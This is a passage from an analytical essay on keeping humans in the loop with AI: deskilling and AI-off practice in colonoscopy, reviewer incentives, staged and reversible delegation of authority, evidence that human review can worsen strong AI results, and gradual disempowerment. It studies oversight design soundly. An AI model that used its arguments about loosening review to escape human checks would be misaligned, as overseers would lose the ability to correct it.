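A trial by Repici and colleagues shows how large that cost might be. According to Sánchez, it randomised 685 patients, and doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of those examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. Suppose a department switches the AI off for one procedure in ten. For every 100 procedures, it loses

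0.1 × (54.8 − 40.4) = 1.44

detections, meaning patients whose adenomas the doctors would have found with AI. In the department described earlier, which does 1,360 colonoscopies a year, that is about 20 patients a year.

In return, suppose the practice prevents a six-point fall in unassisted detection, the size of the drop in Poland. If the AI is unavailable in a share q of procedures, the preserved skill saves 6 × q detections per 100. This repays the loss when

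6 × q = 1.44, so q = 24%

Few hospitals would keep a tool that was unavailable for 24 of every 100 procedures. If one did, its doctors would already be doing more than twice as many procedures without the tool as the practice schedule requires, so they would have little need for scheduled practice. Outages alone therefore can't justify scheduled practice in this example.

The result changes if the skill is also useful while the AI is on. If preserved skill raises assisted detection by s points, the department gains that in the other 90 procedures, and breaks even when

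0.9 × s = 1.44, so s = 1.6

Even without an outage, the benefits of practice would therefore offset its losses if a little over a quarter of the six points carried over into assisted work. I find that plausible because the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view, and a skilled doctor may notice growths that it fails to mark. Assisted doctors also have room to improve. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes trials that examined patients twice in succession. Doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it. A department could test whether skill carries over by randomly assigning half its doctors to AI-off practice, then comparing how many adenomas the two groups find with the AI on.

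The benefit lost to a safeguard also depends heavily on how much the AI helps. The 44 pooled trials described earlier found a gain of eight points, a little over half the gain in the Repici trial. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports almost no difference among 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada.

| Evidence on the AI's benefit | Detections lost per 100 procedures | AI unavailability needed to break even | Gain with the AI on needed to break even |
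|---|---|---|---|
| Repici trial (40.4% to 54.8%) | 1.44 | 24% | 1.6 points |
| 44 pooled trials (36.7% to 44.7%) | 0.80 | 13% | 0.9 points |
| Everyday-setting trial (37.7% to 38.4%) | 0.07 | 1% | 0.1 points |

AI-off practice reduces detection least where the AI adds least, which may include departments that already find many adenomas. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in such settings. Detection with AI was no worse than without it, but increased significantly only in one exploratory subgroup. A department with similar results could schedule plenty of AI-off practice with little loss of detection, though it might also question whether the software is worth its price.

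All these figures assume that the six-point fall would occur without practice, and that practice in one procedure in ten would prevent all of it. Both assumptions are doubtful. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI and detection still fell, so if AI caused the fall, practice in one procedure in ten might prevent very little of it. If practice prevents only three points of the fall, the break-even point for outages in the first row doubles to 48%.

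The calculation also treats every detection as equally valuable. In the Repici trial, the AI's benefit was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and the trial didn't measure how many cancers the AI prevented. The raw count therefore probably overstates both the harm from a missed detection and the benefit of saving one.

Some departments can preserve skill without giving up much of the AI's benefit. A radiologist can read a scan without AI, record her findings and then see the tool's marks before she signs. The patient still gets the AI's help, and the main drawback is the extra time she spends. This is harder in colonoscopy because the camera has moved on by the time the AI's result appears. Endoscopists could use recorded video instead, but that would only give them practice at spotting abnormalities, not at exposing the bowel.

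### Protecting work for juniors

Trainees need more unassisted practice than experts do, and that practice may be riskier for patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials that indicate these endoscopists detect adenomas more often with AI. If a trainee examines a patient without AI, a senior doctor may need to watch closely or repeat part of the examination.

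In an office, the main drawback of unaided practice is the extra time it takes. Suppose a junior lawyer produces 200 drafts a year, taking six hours to write one from scratch or two to correct an AI draft. If she writes one in five unaided, the work takes an extra 160 hours a year, or four working weeks, not including the time a partner spends correcting her mistakes. Clients may refuse to pay for the extra hours, and a rival firm may hire her once she has learned. The firm might reserve only trivial drafts to save money, or quietly drop the practice when it gets busy.

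An exam without AI is cheaper and harder to ignore. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which studies how elite programmers develop their skills, proposes qualification rounds that prohibit AI. People who had delegated their practice to AI would probably fail, so the profession would keep those who had learned to work unaided. The paper also recommends using AI for hints during training, but its data don't show that programmers can be steered towards using it that way.

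A qualification round can select skilled people without producing more of them. If weaker candidates delegate most, a concern raised in the paper, many will learn that they lack the skill only when they fail the round. A firm could reduce this risk by giving shorter unassisted tests from the first month and offering extra practice to those who struggle, but it would have to pay for both the tests and the teaching.

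### Longer horizons and rewards for disagreement

Caosun and Aral suggest judging managers over longer periods to avoid the augmentation trap. For example, a firm could hold back part of a manager's bonus until her team repeats a test without AI three years later. This would give her a reason to care about her team's skill after the first year's savings, but the suggestion comes without evidence that it works. She might leave before the test, or replace weak staff instead of training them. In a small department, chance could easily move the result by several points, so her bonus would depend partly on luck.

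A firm can also change what happens to people who disagree with the AI. In the earlier calculation, F was the cost to a reviewer of wrongly following the AI and O the cost to her of wrongly overriding it. Suppose her employer adds a reward R for every justified override. She now overrides when the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds

O / (O + F + R)

In the earlier example (O = 3 and F = 1), a reward of 2 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. A reward of 6 lowers it to 30%, so she would start rejecting recommendations she thinks are probably right.

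The employer could also reach 50% by cutting O from 3 to 1, which would treat the two kinds of mistake alike. That seems safer to me because it adds no bonus that staff could try to earn with needless overrides. Rewards also require someone to find out later who was right, which is easy for a seeded error but often impossible for a rejected loan application.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. The drawback of removing targets is that reviewers who spend longer on each case will finish fewer of them. The failure of the points scheme in the fractions experiment is a reason for caution about rewards in general, though that scheme rewarded people for using less help, not for being right when the AI is wrong.

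### Separating the reviewer from whoever gains by approval

A loan officer who earns commission on every loan has a reason to accept an AI's recommendation to lend. A developer who wants to go home has a reason to approve whatever the coding agent asks to do next. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an established account in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own attention, and the intention to do the job properly. Separating the reviewer from the developer helps with intention but can reduce knowledge, because the developer knows what the agent is supposed to be doing and an outside reviewer would have to learn it. The organisation has to fund that extra time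 and accept the delay to the work.

A reviewer with no stake in the result may also have little interest in the work. In four workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Faas and colleagues didn't test which approach caught more errors.

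Mitchell and colleagues argue that role separation, breaks and rotation keep working even when a reviewer's judgement declines, because they don't depend on her judgement at that moment. This is convincing for compulsory breaks but only partly true for role separation, since an independent reviewer who no longer reads the files will approve the same mistakes as anyone else. A bank can also formally separate the roles while both people report to a manager whose bonus depends on lending.

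### Planned delegation

All these safeguards are meant to keep a person involved in the decision. An organisation can instead transfer some decisions to AI openly, under rules that set when authority passes to the AI and when it returns to people. Formal and effective authority then change together, so nobody has to sign decisions they no longer make.

Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

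As a rule of thumb, if a physician reviews n cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). Finding none would suggest a rate below 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500. But this assumes that she notices every error. If she catches only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. The stages therefore depend on the quality of the review, which could be tested by deliberately inserting errors.

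The weekly sample is a weaker safeguard. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 2%, she would have only a one-in-three chance of seeing an error in a given week. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but not for a potentially lethal drug.

The stages in this example also move only toward looser control. A fully reversible plan would include a rule for returning the system to an earlier stage, such as after two wrong prescriptions in one month's samples. Without that rule agreed in advance, a manager would have to argue for stricter control when the company was already relying on the savings.

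Dixon proposes a policy that can move in both directions. For a decision about an amount, such as how much to invest, the organisation acts on

w × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − w) × (the reference recommendation)

where w is the AI's share of the authority and the reference comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares and the reference says 40%, a w of 0.25 gives 45%. The organisation raises w as evidence in the AI's favour accumulates and lowers it when the risk grows. The AI's own statement of confidence counts for little, since a system can be confident and wrong.

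The policy is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a belief and revises it as results arrive. In a much simpler version, suppose a benefits office starts with a cautious belief about its AI, equivalent to having seen 2 errors in 20 cases. It then checks 100 cases and finds 1 error, so its estimated error rate falls from 10% to 3/120, or 2.5%. The office lets the AI decide alone when the estimate is below 3% and restores human approval when it is above 4%. If the next 100 cases contain 6 errors, the estimate rises to 9/220, or 4.1%, and officials must approve decisions again.

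A long good record can make this rule too slow. If the office had already checked 1,000 cases and found 10 errors, the same bad batch would raise its estimate only from 1.2% to 1.6%, and the AI would keep its authority. The office would have to give recent cases more weight, at the risk of reacting to bad luck.

Dixon compared the full policy with five simpler ones in simulations and tested it on historical market data. The full policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions straight back towards the reference did better. These tests don't show whether managers would follow the policy under pressure. The formula is also harder to apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, because they can't be partly carried out. An organisation could instead let the AI decide a fraction of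 the cases, but that would be a different policy and need its own test.

Moving authority back to officials also requires that they can still decide cases well. If the reference recommendation comes from officials who haven't decided a case by themselves for five years, the rule may return decisions to people who now make more mistakes than the AI. To maintain a usable fallback, an office would have to keep testing its officials without AI and pay for enough practice to keep their results above a preset minimum.

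## When is it reasonable to let a skill or a decision go?

Keeping people in practice takes staff time and sometimes means missed diagnoses, so an organisation should know what it gets in return. For some skills, it gets very little. People gave up many skills to earlier tools without much regret, and adding a human to an AI system now makes the results worse in some tasks.

### What people gave up to earlier tools

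Few people with GPS miss being able to navigate by the stars. Sharma and colleagues would count such a loss as disempowering only if someone had needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values.

Long arithmetic is a better-studied example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses of calculator use in schools: Hembree and Dessart (1986), which pooled 79 classroom studies, and Ellington (2003), which pooled 54. They found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills.

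However, those pupils were still having maths lessons, so the studies don't show what happens to people who never learn arithmetic. A calculator is almost never wrong, is easy to replace, and leaves its user to decide what to calculate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggests that generative AI may be different because it also composes the thought, but presents this as a hypothesis. Some older tools may have weakened skills too. The same paper cites a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

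### When a human makes a better system worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

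The measures used earlier show how this can happen. With e for the AI's error rate, c for the catch rate and n for the needless override rate, a reviewer improves the results only if

e × c > (1 − e) × n

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, then in every 1,000 cases she corrects 20 errors and introduces about 10. If a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, she corrects 4 errors and still introduces about 10. She is as skilled as before, but once the AI's error rate falls below about 2.4%, her review adds more errors than it corrects.

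The best-known medical example is the GPT-4 trial mentioned at the start, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, while the model alone scored 92%.

The 92% comes from only three runs through the six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's lead over unaided doctors is 2 to 30 percentage points. The researchers refined the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors who used the model had to write their own. Some of the gap between the model alone and those doctors may therefore reflect how they used it, which training could improve.

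Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA that takes the argument much further. In it, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will probably make care worse. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty physicians scored 15.9% on a subset of those cases. They also point to chess, where a computer first beat the world champion in 1997 and computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017.

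If they are right, insisting on a human decision also harms some patients. A patient whose doctor overrules the software's correct diagnosis is harmed as much as one whose software gets it wrong, though a hospital may be less likely to investigate. The essay's opening, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, adds that deskilling will probably widen the gap between doctors and AI. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion, since one runs an AI health company and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

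### Do newer comparisons support this?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. They found the same pattern: people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, so an organisation can't use most of this research to decide whether it needs the human. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

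*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) also reports that AI outscored doctors on written cases. When choosing diagnostic tests in 149 primary care cases, physicians scored 66.9 out of 100, while general-purpose models scored between 72.1 (Gemini) and 90.3 (Claude Opus). The doctors and models worked separately, so the scores don't show what a doctor would have added to the models' choices.

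Other evidence suggests that how people work with AI matters a great deal. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, and GPT-4o, an older model, got 71%. Conversation with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points, enough to beat the model alone. Riedl and Weidmann also applied their analysis to an earlier dataset, in which people received AI advice but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

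Combining human and AI opinions can also work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

People may also do badly in experiments because they never find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on results. Studies that gave feedback had better results, though this finding is tentative.

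High scores on cases also don't guarantee healthier patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor with AI is safer than AI alone, or the reverse. It would have to test its staff, the AI, and the two together on the kinds of cases it sees. Even if the AI alone performs best, there may be other reasons to keep people involved.

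### Five reasons to keep a skill or a decision

**The AI may fail, or its supplier may withdraw it.** This is a reason to have a backup, which could be a second AI system. It justifies keeping a human skill only if the work can't wait and no other backup is good enough. A hospital can postpone most routine screening for a week, but not the scan of a patient with a suspected stroke. Even if it has no other good backup, it needs only enough practised staff for the urgent cases.

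**Someone must detect the AI's errors.** This is a reason to keep a skill or decision only if people do detect those errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They chose tasks that AI still often gets wrong. Groups of three raters without AI help were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%.

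Nobody found a reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Across 260 combinations of datasets and selection methods, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Seeing Sonnet's suggestions also made the raters worse at correcting its errors. On the items Sonnet got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time without the suggestions and 20.6% with them. The raters were online workers, so experts might do better. Still, the results suggest that people are most useful as a check when they judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, which requires them to keep the skill.

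**The profession must train new experts.** The organisation has to ask what it will need them for. A skill that nobody uses at work can still be worth teaching if it leads to one that people do need, as arithmetic leads to algebra. If AI takes over the whole chain of tasks, most of that training is wasted. But a profession can stop training people within a year and take decades to start again, so it makes sense to keep at least a small training programme while the future is uncertain.

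**People may have a claim to a human decision-maker.** In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association responded to the JAMA essay by saying that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. That is partly a guess about what patients want. A hospital could ask them, and some might choose the more accurate system.

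People have a stronger claim to deal with someone who can change the result when an authority uses its power over them and they can't go elsewhere. They may want to explain their circumstances, hear the reasons and know who is answerable, and an official who can't change the result gives them very little of this. An organisation could often meet the claim through a proper appeal.

**The decision may involve values as well as facts.** If two people agree on all the facts but still disagree about what to do, a more accurate AI won't settle the matter. For example, they may disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found. But people can often decide this once, by setting a threshold, and let the AI apply it to thousands of cases.

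Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a model for delegation in American administrative law. Congress delegates decisions to agencies that know more than it does, but it must give them a guiding principle and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. The agencies must give their true reasons and consult the public. Caputo is writing about AI governance, but the same conditions would suit a benefits office that wants to delegate decisions to software.

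### Many sensible delegations at once

An organisation could apply all five tests correctly to each decision and still contribute to the problem described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which none of the tests detects. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, each institution has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors. The institutions then have less need to respond to what people want, even if elections and property rights remain formally intact and no AI seeks power.

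Replacing one official with AI may make almost no difference to whether anyone resists an unjust rule, but replacing many could remove an important safeguard. Suppose 200 officials have to apply such a rule, and each has a 2% chance per year of refusing or complaining publicly. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 98%. If AI takes over their work and leaves ten overseers, the chance falls to 18%.

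One objection is that human staff often fail to prevent injustice. The Dutch tax authority's case officers, for example, did not stop the childcare benefits scandal. Still, an institution staffed by people has some chance of internal resistance, while a fully automated one has only the resistance its designers build in. It is hard to say how much internal resistance has achieved in practice.

Voters and owners could take back delegated decisions, but they would need people who still know how to do the work, and they might have to accept higher costs than their competitors. The rules discussed earlier for reversing a delegation would help a single office, but they wouldn't remove the pressure to match competitors' costs.

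Societies already delegate a great deal to experts whom most people can't check, such as those at the agencies Caputo describes. This is a good reason to think delegation isn't always dangerous. But agency staff are citizens who live under the rules they make, and their institutions still depend on human work. An AI system would need other controls to replace these two checks.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a theory about the future. It gives a reason to look at delegations in total, but it doesn't identify which ones to refuse. A government could keep a list of the decisions it has automated and check how many people in each agency can still stop or change a policy. The concern is much greater for courts, police and benefits than for software that measures tumours.

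### Would better alignment make oversight unnecessary?

If an AI system reliably did what people wanted and was more accurate than they were, checking its work would waste time and, by the earlier calculation, add errors. So as an AI's error rate falls, a hospital or office could reasonably move from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample.

People still need to check whether the system is aligned, and to keep checking as the software and its uses change. Even a well-aligned AI can have outdated information. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, points out that a more capable coding agent still can't account for a team's reversal of a decision if nobody recorded the change.

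Alignment also leaves open whose wishes the system should follow. A ministry may want to reduce spending while a claimant wants her case heard, so an AI that perfectly serves the ministry may not serve her.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, objects more radically that even an AI acting in humanity's best interests could leave people like adults under a legal guardian who decides better than they would. They would gradually lose the ability to decide. Krook assumes that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy, which is too strong for ordinary delegation, since a patient who lets software read her scan keeps control of her life. The objection has more force if people hand over their choice of work, partner or government, or can no longer reclaim a decision they have delegated.

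### Three cases

These reasons can lead to three arrangements. Under retention, the people who do the work keep the skill and make the decision. Under a reserve, a smaller group keeps practising the skill. Under open automation, the organisation discloses that the AI decides and doesn't ask anyone to sign the decision.

| Reason to keep people | Polyp detection | Welfare eligibility | Code review |
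|---|---|---|---|
| The AI may fail or disappear | Weak, as most screening can wait | Strong, as claimants need money on time | Moderate, as most changes can wait but urgent repairs can't |
| Someone must detect errors | Moderate | Strong, especially for refusals | Moderate, as tests catch many errors |
| New experts | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| A claim to a human decision | Weak | Strong | Usually none |
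| Values | Weak | Strong | Depends on what the software does |

**Polyp detection** is a skill that a hospital could reasonably maintain in only a small reserve of experts. A laboratory can establish whether a growth is an adenoma, and few patients would mind whether a person or a computer saw it first. Whatever the hospital decides about detection, it still needs an endoscopist to guide the camera and remove the growth. It could let most of its endoscopists rely on the software's marks while a few regularly work without them. Those few would test new versions of the software and teach trainees.

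This changes if unassisted skill also helps doctors find more adenomas with the AI on. Under the earlier assumptions, a benefit of 1.6 percentage points would be enough to justify regular practice for everyone. Other kinds of screening may need less human skill. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system checked for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting the targets set in advance. A clinic could reasonably openly automate that first check and send positive cases to a doctor.

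**Welfare eligibility decisions** are worth keeping with human staff when the office may refuse someone. The claimant can't take her case to another state, a mistake may leave her unable to pay her rent, and terms such as "reasonable effort to find work" require value judgements. The office could openly automate clear approvals where the law allows, but it would need a rule about who pays for wrong ones, because claimants suffer if the office later demands the money back.

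Suppose the AI drafts refusals for 6,000 of the 20,000 claims the office handles each year. If officials spend five minutes on every draft, they use about 1,670 hours a year and often see only the draft. Working through the documents for an hour before each refusal would take 6,000 hours, which would require nearly three more full-time staff. If the office can't afford them, it could spend its 1,670 hours on appeals instead. If a quarter of refused claimants appealed, each would get a full hour, leaving about 170 hours to check unchallenged refusals. This is a weaker safeguard than checking every refusal, since the people least able to appeal may need help most, but it is better than signing all 20,000 drafts after a quick look.

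**Code review** favours open automation of routine checks. Gholinejad models what happens when AI writes more code than people can read. Each change relies on k pieces of knowledge about the project, and each piece has a probability s of being out of date. The number of changes based on outdated knowledge that get past review is

r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρ × d)

where r is the number of changes, ρ is the share that people review and d is the share of such changes that a reviewer catches. With Gholinejad's illustrative values (k = 5, s = 0.05 and d = 0.8), a team that reads all of its 100 weekly changes lets through about 5. If AI triples the output and the team still reads 100, about 50 get through. An automatic check that covered all 300 and caught 90% would let through about 7.

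This model uses invented numbers, and Gholinejad developed a tool that performs such checks. The check also works only if the project's written records are current. In a sample of 452 popular code repositories, about half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the code, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations no longer existed.

Gholinejad therefore wants people to approve the decisions that the code must follow, such as which data one part of a system may send to another, instead of trying to read every change. These decisions are far fewer than the changes, and disagreements about cost and risk arise over them. A company would still need some engineers who can read code closely, to investigate failures and review changes that could expose private data or that nobody could undo. If the software decides who receives benefits, its eligibility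 rules also need the kind of human decision that the welfare office needs, because an error in those rules could wrongly deny benefits to thousands of people at once.
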